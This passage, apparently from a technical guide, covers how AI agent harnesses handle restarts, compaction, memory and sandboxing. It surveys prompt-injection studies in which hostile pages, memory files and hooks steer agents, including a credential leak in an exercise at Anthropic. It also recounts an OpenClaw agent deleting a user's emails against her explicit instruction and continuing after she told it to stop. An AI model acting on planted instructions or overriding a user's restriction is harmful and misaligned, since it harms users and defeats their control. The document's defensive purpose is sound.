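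Researchers disagree about why models perform worse in multi-turn conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that leaving the model's earlier replies out of the context recovered part of the loss on maths problems. Some models had invented a detail in one reply and carried it through to a wrong answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. They reduced the loss by rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions. On either account, restarting with one complete request should help, because the new session contains no old replies and the task is clearer.

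The problem may also shrink as models improve. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, although they say the most advanced models still show the gap. An agent that receives a clear task at the start may lose less performance than these conversational tests suggest.

The evidence for agents is weaker than it first appears. Wen and colleagues report that the undefended agent's success fell from 44.46% on short tasks to 19.08% on long ones. But they weighted each figure by its group's share of all tasks, so the two add up to the overall success rate of 63.54%. If there were fewer long tasks than short ones, the second figure would be lower even if the agent did equally well on both.

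### Continuing compared with restarting

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, made a more direct comparison. They gave agents long engineering tasks, and after each failed submission a program named the first requirement that the agent had missed. The agent could then continue, restart with the original files and a record of its failures, or rewind both its context and its files to a point that it chose. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

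| Benchmark and model | Continue | Restart | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

Restarting helped on MettleBench but hurt on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench themselves, and many of its tasks include operations that the agent can't undo, such as deleting old versions of code, so getting the original files back is especially valuable there. On other tasks, a restart may mostly throw away good work.

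These restarts reset the files as well as the context, while an ordinary fresh session resets only the context. Another experiment with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench separates the two effects. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound both, the agent completed 87.8% of tasks. When they rewound only the files, it completed 65.9%, so clearing the abandoned work from the context made a large difference. But when they rewound only the context, it completed 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it continued without rewinding anything. Its context no longer matched the files on disk. A new session that starts by inspecting the files could avoid that confusion, but it couldn't recover a file that the old session had overwritten.

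*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested restarting a coding agent when a monitor judged that it seemed likely to fail. The paper's percentages imply that, with the open model Qwen3.6-27B and the most sensitive setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, 80 of which would have succeeded. Bare restarts rescued about 23 failing runs but lost about 22 good ones, so the success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new session could also inspect and reuse the old session's code edits, restarts rescued about 33 runs and lost seven, raising the success rate to 71.8%.

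Across the three models in that experiment, restarts alone added 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, and restarts that offered the old edits added 3.0 to 5.2. A restart is much less useful when it interrupts work that was going well, which the harness can't always detect.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes a stronger claim, that clearing the context before a retry always helps. Yang's formula for the chance of success within K attempts in the same context is

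1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)^(K − 1),

where p is the chance on the first attempt and r is a lower chance on each later one. The main example is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%, so Yang concludes that failed attempts contaminated the context and reduced the chance of success to 11.3%.

The formula fits the example exactly because Yang calculated r from the 81.2% that the formula is supposed to explain. In the same paper, fresh attempts also fall short of what independence would predict. One agent solved 33.2% of its tasks in a single attempt and 49.5% in five fresh ones, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Some tasks are too hard for the agent every time, which could also explain much of the first example. The Terminal-Bench results also contradict the advice to always clear the context.

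Helper agents have mixed results too. *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept planning in one context and gave searches and difficult analysis to helpers. With the model DeepSeek-V4, this raised the score on a set of general research questions from 56.6% to 66.7%. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, the score on a set of web research questions fell from 32.0% to 25.3%.

### When to restart

Restarting is most useful before a privileged step that follows reading untrusted text. In the pull request example, one session reads the stranger's code and produces a verdict. A second session, which has never read the code, holds the deploy credential and releases the software. The harness only needs to track whether untrusted text has entered the context, for example with labels like those in FIDES, and doesn't have to detect an attack. Meta's Rule of Two allows a new session for the same reason. Someone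 still has to check the verdict, because a hostile comment may have influenced it.

Starting a fresh session loses the least useful context when the agent changes tasks. An agent that has finished sorting invoices needs almost nothing from that session to plan a trip, but if it continued in the same session, any malicious instructions in an invoice would stay in its context. IBM's *Context poisoning*, part of the documentation for its coding assistant Bob, recommends separate tasks for unrelated steps.

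Starting a fresh session is reasonable when the agent keeps making the same mistake. IBM tells users to look for repeated suggestions, tool calls that no longer match the request, and corrections that work once before the problem returns. It recommends starting a new task instead of sending a corrective message, which may only hide the problem for one or two exchanges. IBM gives no measurements, but its advice fits the MettleBench results.

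A harness can also count failures, so that it doesn't rely on the agent to notice that it is stuck. HyMem, for instance, refreshes its planning context after a helper fails three times in a row, keeping a structured summary. The limit is a matter of judgement, because a low one interrupts agents that were about to succeed and a high one lets them make more changes that a new session will have to deal with.

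Suspected prompt injection calls for a faster response. The harness should stop the session before the next tool call runs. Restarting then removes the hostile text from the context, whereas a warning like Claude Code's leaves it there. Someone should check what the old session changed before the new one begins, since the attack may already have worked.

### What the user loses

An agent in a new session has to learn the task again. If the user said in passing to leave the billing folder alone, the agent won't have that instruction unless it is in the hand-off or the standing rules. IBM's new tasks keep the rules and the project files but not the conversation. Losing the conversation can make a restart less safe, because an automated check that relies on the user's messages may lose the same instruction.

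The agent also repeats work. In the experiments by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, bare restarts increased total token use by 7.2% to 18.2%, even after accounting for the tokens the monitor saved by stopping runs early. Restarts that offered the old edits used 20.5% to 43.8% more tokens.

Repeating a step that affects things outside the agent's own files can do harm. A new session with no record that an invoice was paid may pay it again. AgentRewind avoids this for the steps it keeps by restoring their results from a log instead of running the calls again. It can't undo a payment or network request made after the point it returns to.

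Starting a fresh session also removes the reasons for earlier choices. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat calls that have just failed, points out that clearing the context discards the diagnosis of the failure along with the failure itself. The new session may choose the same broken approach because it has no record that the approach failed.

One task in AgentRewind shows how serious this can become. An agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the files were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent that continued made the repairs but used a wrong setting for the catalogue, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It couldn't recreate the broken files exactly and met nine of the ten requirements.

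The restarting agent got the six files back each time but lost the finished repairs. It made 26 new attempts, failed in different ways and finally met eight of the ten requirements. The agent that could rewind made the same wrong choice at first, then returned to the point just before the catalogue. It kept its repairs, used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

### When the new session reads the same page

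Starting a fresh session does not protect against a hostile page if the agent opens it again. Once the harness adds the page to the new context, the model reads it before every later step, as it did in the old session.

Automatic restarts can help an attacker. Suppose a page has a 5% chance of taking over each session that reads it. If a check blocks an unrelated step and the harness restarts the work three times, four sessions read the page. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the page takes over at least one of them is about 19%.

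AgentSys avoids giving a worker the same hostile text twice by cleaning the tool's output before the worker starts again. Cleaning can also remove information that the task needs. When Wen and colleagues cleaned every tool result in advance, only 0.18% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 50.85% of its ordinary tasks. The full system cleans an output only after the validator has rejected a call, which preserves more of the useful text.

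If the hostile page is one of several sources, the harness can block it and let the new session use the others. An agent reviewing a pull request can't skip the stranger's code, because its task is to read it. In that case, the new session needs less access than the old one, with no deploy credential and no way to send data out, so that obeying a hostile comment in the code would do little harm.

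An unclear request causes the same problem without an attacker. A new session that receives "cancel my job" again may pick the same wrong job, so the user has to say which job she means.

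## What carries over from one session to the next

A hostile instruction can reach a new session even if the agent never reopens the page it came from. The old session may have saved it in a notes file, copied it into a summary or written it into the project's code, and the new session will then read it as part of its own material. A fresh start depends on an empty context, but also on what the old session could write to and what the new one will read, run or use to log in.

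### What clearing the context leaves in place

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that the user doesn't have to explain a project twice. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex loads one called AGENTS.md. These files hold project rules and preferences, and the agent can often edit them. Other agents store notes and search them when a task seems to need it.

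| What survives | Does clearing the context touch it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files loaded at the start | No, and the new session reads them before it does anything else | Restoring the version from before the old session |
| Notes the agent searches | No, but they have no effect until a search finds them | Deleting entries written after the hostile text arrived |
| A summary of the old session | Only if the harness leaves the summary out | Starting again from the user's own messages |
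| Files the agent wrote | No | Restoring them from version control |
| Changed settings and hooks | No | Restoring them from a copy the agent can't edit |
| Live credentials | No, and a leaked password still works | Revoking them and issuing new ones |
| Effects already sent out | No | Often nothing, though someone may be able to cancel an order |

Changed settings are the first thing to check after a suspected attack, because a hook runs without any decision by the model. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's global memory files and one of its hooks. The changes persisted across sessions, projects and restarts of the computer. Anthropic has since blocked that specific method.

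### How often saved instructions take effect

An attack through memory works only if the agent saves hostile text in one session, loads or finds it in a later one, and then acts on it. Four studies from 2026 measured different steps in this process.

Yang, He and colleagues (*Zombie Agents*, February 2026) sent test agents to a hostile web page, then gave them 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's command. Dash, Ge and colleagues (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, June 2026) ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, and Hermes, a similar agent from Nous Research. They inspected the agent's memory after the first session, then asked a related question in a second one.

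In July, Gadgil and colleagues planted hostile text directly in memory files and tested only what happened afterwards. In September, in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave OpenClaw and Claude Code quiz questions containing a hidden instruction. They then started a new session, asked for something ordinary, such as a calendar event, and checked whether the agent leaked private information while doing it.

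| Study | Agents | Saved to memory | Acted on later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Test agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash | No comparable rate | About 77% with raw history kept, about 3% to 15% with rewritten notes |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% of the cases where saving succeeded |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% of the cases where saving succeeded |
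| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | Not measured, since the researchers planted the text | 23.3% to 63.3%, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5%, starting from poisoned memory |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7%, starting from poisoned memory |

Only the February figures come close to covering the whole chain, but the researchers made sure that the agent visited the hostile page. For agents with a searchable memory, they used 300 baited tasks and a store of 3,000 entries, which is far more exposure than most users would have. The comparison between kinds of memory is more useful than the absolute rates. An agent that keeps its raw history also keeps the attack word for word, while rewriting the history into short lessons usually removes it.

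Multiplying the June rates for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives a rate for the whole chain of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes saving things more readily and automatically putting its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw's memory enters the context only when the agent searches it. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the harness.

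In the September results for Claude Code, the later rate is higher than the saving rate, so it can't be the rate for the whole chain. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw. The OpenClaw estimate is about eight times the one from June, but the studies used different models and attacks, and Huang and colleagues always followed up with the kind of task that would trigger the saved instruction. A user who never creates calendar events wouldn't trigger an instruction about them.

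The studies' results also seem to differ on how easily an agent saves a stranger's instructions. Huang and colleagues succeeded in at least about two-thirds of attempts, but Gadgil and colleagues say that their early attempts to make agents overwrite memory files did not easily succeed. The difference may be due to the models. Gadgil and colleagues' July study used Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models, while Huang and colleagues' September study ran Claude Code on models from DeepSeek and on Qwen3-Max, so the 66.9% is not an estimate for Claude Code with a Claude model.

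Once planted text is in a memory file, even strong models may follow it, depending on the instruction. In ten trials each, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a planted rule to write code that exposed the user's private login key. But Opus installed an outdated package with known security flaws in nine trials, and GPT-5.5 did in eight. The planted note looked like an ordinary project requirement, and the agent had little reason to question it.

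Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it either. When Gadgil and colleagues ran a sequence of three sessions, Opus refused to expose the key every time but never removed the rule from the file. In another test, it recognised a planted rule and offered to delete it, but waited for the user's answer. Asking before changing someone's files is polite, but a later session on a weaker model could still obey the rule.

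Code from an earlier session can also make an agent less careful in a later one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule about the login key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the agent finding harmful code already in the project and treating it as normal. Some of the increase may be chance, since Haiku followed the rule in eight of ten trials when they ran the first session as a separate test.

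Reminders help mainly before anything is saved to memory. Huang and colleagues told the agents not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. For the calendar attack on Claude Code, this reduced the save rate from 83.3% to 6.7% for PDF files, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% for plain text. A similar reminder in the later session, to get confirmation before sharing information, left the rate on Claude Code unchanged at 96.7%.

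Scanning for suspicious text also misses many attacks. The best of the four prompt injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that contained a recognisable command, but only 42.5% of those that looked like plain facts or records of past work. A false statement about company procedure can change what the agent does next month without containing an instruction.

Controlling what the agent can save is safer. A session that reads a stranger's text can have read-only memory, or the harness can hold each new entry until the user approves it. Each entry also needs a record of its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, condensed memories kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

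### Why compaction is not a restart

Compaction removes most of the old text, but it doesn't give the agent a fresh start. The model that writes the summary first reads all of that text, including anything hostile, and carries whatever it judges important into the next context. Dash and colleagues found that attacks aimed at this step got their text into long-term memory 45% of the time on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes.

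A summary can also make hostile text look more trustworthy than it was. Before compaction, the harness has a record of which messages came from the user and which came from a file or web page. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined how nine coding agents handle that record. Five turn the conversation into one block of plain text before summarising it. In 87% to 100% of tests on those five, a false approval from a file ended up in the summary as the user's own instruction.

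The other four agents keep the sender of each message in a separate field, and the same attack never succeeded on them. The hostile text often still appeared in their summaries, but it was described as something the agent had read in a document. Even a well-designed compaction step can therefore keep hostile text that a fresh session would drop.

Once the summary misattributes an instruction, the agent is unlikely to notice. When the user had told the agent not to touch a folder, it planned around that folder in 98% of tests. When the instruction came from a file but the summary credited it to the user, the agent did so in 92%. Compacting five times in a row did not correct the error, because each round started from the previous summary, which already contained it.

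Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee, a company that sells security software. Most of the tests ran the agents' summarising components inside his own test code. The main comparison used only 15 tests per agent, but a split this clear is unlikely to be due to chance. He also tested a repair, in which the harness compares every statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. This caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content. Keeping the sender's identity attached to each message is better because it leaves less to repair.

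### When the summary drops the user's rule

Compaction can also remove an instruction that the agent still needs. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her screenshots, which show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued. She had to run to the computer and shut the agent down by hand.

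According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This fits the facts but isn't certain, because she also says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had earlier deleted the standing instructions to "be proactive" and might have missed one.

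The agent later said that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence against her explanation because her question had just repeated the rule. The agent also said that it had written the rule into its memory file, which Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes would survive compaction. But a memory file doesn't enforce the rules in it, and written rules did not stop Replit's agent. Removing the agent's ability to delete email would have protected the inbox whatever the summary contained.

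In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different model and a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary kept the user's restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent made unauthorized deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the restriction (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%).

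Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same in a broader test with seven models and rules such as a spending limit. The models never broke a rule they could still read in full, but after compaction they broke 30% of them. The rate was 38% when the summary left out the rule and zero when the summary kept it. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. An agent that seemed careful with its own summaries broke the rules in 53% of tests when it received another model's summaries.

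Rules specific to one user or company are the most vulnerable. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six for rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing private data. A model has no general reason to avoid the billing folder, so if the summary omits that rule, nothing else is likely to keep the model out.

Developers may not notice the loss, because the agent can still do its work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the scores of models with very large context windows on long tasks. In real coding sessions, though, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by reading the project files, but the user's restrictions usually exist only in the conversation.

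A harness can avoid most of this by keeping the restrictions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues tested a separate step that extracts the restrictions and adds them back after compaction. It preserved more than 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction and saw no violations. Rules in the system message, where the harness puts its standing instructions, weren't lost during compaction.

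Restating the rule does not always make up for a bad summary. In the inbox test, repeating it in the next user message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues show one summary that had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The agent then has a task that contradicts the restriction, and may follow the task. The hand-off therefore has to preserve the original request as well as the limits on it.

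Some harnesses could also postpone the problem by replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarising. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding test in which agents using placeholders solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, at lower cost. This method leaves the user's messages untouched and removes old web pages and files from the agent's context, although anything the agent wrote about them stays.

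### A hand-off for the pull request

In the pull request example, one session reads the stranger's code and a second, which holds the deploy credential, releases the software. Suppose the user's first message was "Review this pull request and prepare the release," and the second was "Don't release anything until I say yes, and leave the billing folder alone."

The reviewing agent shouldn't write the hand-off, because it has read the stranger's code and may be following instructions hidden there. The harness can assemble it from its own records and ask the agent to fill in only what requires judgement:

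| Field | Who fills it in | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Harness | An exact copy, in their original order |
| Version reviewed | Harness | The identifier that the code host gave this version |
| Test results | Harness | The number of tests that passed and failed |
| Verdict | Reviewing agent | "Accept", "reject" or "ask a person" |
| Files of concern | Reviewing agent | Numbers from the harness's list of changed files |
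| Steps already taken | Harness | The type, time and reference number of each outside action |

The harness rejects any output that doesn't match the required format, such as a verdict with an explanation attached. A hostile comment may still cause the agent to answer "accept", and the stranger's tests may report false results. But neither a verdict from a list of three nor a count of failed tests can contain a command. The worst remaining outcome is a wrong verdict, which a person can check before the release.

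File names are a less obvious risk, because the stranger chose them and a long name can contain an instruction. Passing the release session a number instead of the name avoids this, and the harness can still use the number to show the user the actual file. The same goes for the pull request's title and branch name.

The hand-off leaves out the stranger's description, the comments, the test output and the agent's reasons for its verdict. These can go into a report for the user, which the release session can't open. The hand-off also leaves out commands, web addresses and any notes the reviewing agent saved. The deploy credential comes from the harness's owner and never passes through the first session.

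The identifier ties the verdict to one version of the code. If the stranger adds another change after the review, the identifier no longer matches and the harness has to start a new review. The list of steps already taken prevents the second session from repeating one of them, such as posting a comment on the pull request.

The second session must receive the user's messages verbatim because a paraphrase can change their meaning. Suppose a user writes, "Don't release anything until I say yes, and leave the billing folder alone." The paraphrase "The user wants the release prepared after review" sounds accurate, but it omits the need for her approval and the restriction on the billing folder. That session should begin with her exact words, which the harness puts in the standing instructions and reinserts after any compaction.

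Copying all her messages is safer than asking a model to pick out the restrictions, because even the extraction step that preserved more than 90% of them would sometimes miss one. Copying everything adds little text, since a user's messages are usually short compared with the files an agent reads. The messages should stay in order because a later one may withdraw an earlier rule. If she pasted part of the pull request into a message, the copy would bring the stranger's text into the second session, so the harness should show her the hand-off before that session starts.

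The pull request may also have changed AGENTS.md or the project's settings. If the second session opened the stranger's version of the project normally, it would load those changes as trusted instructions, which would defeat the purpose of the careful hand-off. The harness therefore has to load memory files and settings from the last version that the project's owner approved. Building the release may still run the stranger's code, so the build should happen in an isolated environment.

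### How much to pass on

When the first session passes on little information, the second has to repeat work, such as finding out again why a release failed. Passing on more saves this effort but makes hostile text and old mistakes more likely to carry over.

Memory can also carry over facts that are no longer true. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes memory stores that only added entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents using these stores did worse than agents with no memory.

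The expected-cost rule for permission prompts can be adapted to this choice. Let s be the value of the work that a richer hand-off saves, d the amount it adds to the chance of a harmful action, and L the loss from that action. The richer hand-off is worth having when

s > d × L.

Suppose passing on the reviewer's full notes saves $5 of repeated work but raises the chance of harm by one in a thousand. In the release session, where a harmful action might lose $20,000, the added risk costs $20, so the notes should be left out. In a session that only continues fixing the tests, with no credentials and no way to publish anything, the loss might be $200. The added risk costs 20 cents, so the notes are worth passing on.

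These figures are invented, and an operator will rarely know d. But one session can do 100 times as much damage as the other, so even a poor estimate of d may distinguish them. The same project can use both hand-offs. The agent that fixes the tests gets the detailed notes and the user's exact words, while the agent that holds the deploy credential gets only the six fields.

The user's restrictions and the record of completed actions belong in every hand-off, however narrow, since leaving them out would save very little text.

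## How isolated execution environments limit harm

A careful hand-off keeps a stranger's instructions out of the session that releases the software, but something still has to run the stranger's tests. Running them in an isolated environment limits what they can access, so the operator doesn't have to know beforehand whether the code is hostile.

### Files, network, processes and credentials

An isolated environment needs limits on files, network connections, processes (running programs) and credentials. The table shows what a hostile test in the pull request could do if the operator left out just one of these limits.

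| Missing limit | What the test could do |
|---|---|
| Files | Alter a start-up file elsewhere on the machine, which later runs with the user's full access |
| Network | Send the project's private source code to the attacker |
| Processes | Leave a program running after the review, or get an unrestricted program to act for it |
| Credentials | Use the deploy credential over a connection that the network rules allow |

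Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file and network limits also depend on each other. An agent with an open network connection can send out any login key it can read. An agent that can change any file can alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The limits have to apply to every program that an agent's command starts. A harness can inspect a command before it runs, but NVIDIA points out that it can't monitor or control what the command then launches. Zed, which makes a code editor, similarly argues against relying on rules that ban particular commands, because an agent can usually run a banned program through a permitted one. When the operating system enforces the limits, they apply to all of these programs.

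Credentials are easy to overlook. In the pull request example, the deploy credential is stored in the repository, so an operator who copies the whole repository into a sandbox copies the credential too. The owner has to move it out of the repository, and should replace it if the project's history still contains it.

An agent can often use an account without holding its password or token. In Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to the code host. A hostile test might still get bad code onto that branch, but it couldn't steal the token.

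Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise that shows why these limits need to hold whatever the user seems to want. In February 2026, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a check based on the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such tricks.

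### From a restricted command to a separate machine

The main kinds of isolation differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program relies on to open files and network connections. *SideKernel* (2026) distinguishes methods that use the host's kernel from those that run their own. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in a shared kernel can escape the isolated environment.

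Operating-system restrictions are the lightest method. The command runs on the user's own machine with her installed programs, and the kernel blocks any access the rules don't allow. Claude Code, Codex and Zed all use Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap on Linux.

A container gives a program its own set of files but still shares the host's kernel. How well it protects the host depends largely on what the owner connects to it. If a container has access to the user's home folder and an open network connection, a hostile test run inside it has most of the access it would take to do harm. Some operators add gVisor, a layer that intercepts and filters the program's requests to the kernel.

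A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own stripped-down kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't immediately expose the host. A remote machine moves the work off the user's computer, but the user then has to trust its operator with her code.

The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and on ratings in Anthropic's deployment guide for developers.

| Method | Shared with the user's machine | Start-up and running cost | Set-up effort |
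|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, installed programs and any files the rules leave open | Very low | Low |
| Container | Kernel and any folders the owner connects | Low once it has started | Medium to high |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and any folders the owner connects | High, since a whole system has to start | Medium to high |
| Remote machine | Only what the user uploads or connects | Similar to a virtual machine, on someone else's hardware | Almost none if a provider runs it |

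Anthropic ranks these overheads without giving start-up times. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a system built on operating-system restrictions, with a goal of starting in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that a container's overhead can be out of proportion to a command that runs for only 50 milliseconds.

A weaker isolation method is sometimes the better choice. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains how Cursor, a code editor, chose a method for macOS. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers could run only Linux programs. Cursor chose Seatbelt because it could restrict ordinary Mac programs, even though Apple had deprecated it in 2016.

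A developer can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't, so Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside, so the agent could still help the user when the machine crashed.

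### A browser with nobody logged in

A browser needs separate treatment because its logins let it act on other people's computers. After a user logs in to her bank, the bank's site treats further requests from that browser as hers. Running the browser in a virtual machine protects the files on her laptop, but if she is logged in to her bank there, a malicious page could still lead the agent to move her money.

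An agent that reads unfamiliar pages should therefore have a new browser profile without saved logins, passwords or history. Meta's hypothetical research assistant, described earlier, works this way. Instructions on a hostile page can still cause the agent to submit a form or open another address, but the agent would do so only as an anonymous visitor.

Network limits help less here than with the stranger's tests, because a research agent has to visit sites that nobody approved in advance. The protection comes mainly from keeping private information out of the session. Even the task can contain such information, since a search for treatments for a rare disease reveals something about the person who asked.

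An agent using a logged-out browser can't open pages that require a login. If the user logs in partway through, the agent can act through her account while text from earlier pages is still in its context. Work that needs an account therefore belongs in a separate session with a separate browser.

Some products narrow web access instead. OpenAI (2026) describes the settings it uses for Codex internally, which let the agent search only pages stored in OpenAI's own cache, not live sites. A stored page can still contain hostile text. By contrast, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that when Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop. The sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover this, so Claude relies on a permission prompt for each application.

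### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's security team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. Its main concern is prompt injection through material such as repositories and pull requests.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to known destinations | Required | Stops code from sending data out or giving an attacker remote control |
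| Block writes outside the project folder | Required | Some files elsewhere run automatically, with no sandbox around them |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Required | Hooks and tool settings can hold commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Hides other secrets and makes the machine harder to explore |
| Isolate the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Hooks and tool servers otherwise keep the user's full access |
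| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel could let code escape |
| Ask every time an action would cross the boundary | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover later actions that nobody has seen |
| Supply secrets from outside | Recommended | An agent can't leak a secret it doesn't have |
| Clear or replace the environment regularly | Recommended | Old code and secrets otherwise build up inside |

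The required controls mainly block ways out of the sandbox. A hostile test that can write only inside the project might ruin it, but the owner probably has another copy. It is more serious if the test can change the user's start-up files, because code added there can run later without the sandbox's restrictions.

Configuration files need their own rule because many are inside the project folder, where the agent normally has permission to write. A poisoned hook in a shared repository can also affect everyone who downloads it.

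Products may not meet the whole list by default. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands blocks writes outside the project, but by default it lets commands read most of the computer. It also doesn't restrict file-editing tools, hooks or outside tool servers. Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code behind the same kind of boundary.

The boundary also has to exist before the agent opens the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a pull request, and a hook in its settings ran as soon as Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading such settings.

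### Working on a copy

An isolated environment can also give the agent a copy of the files to change, so that its changes reach the real files only after someone has accepted them. *Shall We Approve?* applied a similar idea to single commands, using an automated check of what a command had done in a sandbox.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that stages a whole session. Suppose the agent edits one file, deletes another and creates a folder:

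1. The file system saves the edited version separately and leaves the original alone. It only marks the second file as deleted.
2. The agent sees the project as if its changes were real, so it can go on working and run tests.
3. The user reviews the differences, then commits the changes, discards them or leaves them for later.
4. If she discards them, the file system throws away its record of the changes. The real files were never different.

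The agent can't commit its own changes, for the same reason that it must not answer its own approval requests.

Staging gets harder when several agents work on the same project. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a system in which each agent can try a different fix on its own branch, which starts as a view of the same files. When one branch commits, the system applies all of its changes at once and invalidates the other branches. This prevents a slower agent from overwriting the accepted fix with work based on old files, but it also discards anything useful in the invalidated branches.

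*Aegis OS* (2026) tries to keep that work by merging changes that don't overlap. But changes to different lines can still conflict. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call using the old name. Aegis OS therefore lets the operator supply a check, such as compiling the program, which runs in a sandbox on the merged copy. If the check fails, the real files stay unchanged and the agent receives the error message. The operator should keep the check where agents can't edit it, because an agent that rewrote it could get a broken change accepted.

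For most software projects, pull requests already provide much of this protection. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent fixing a bug in a private repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it can't merge or deploy the change. Suppose the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent might follow them and propose both changes, but the repository's rules should block them. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and these rules still apply if an attacker has complete control of the agent.

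### What rollback can't reach

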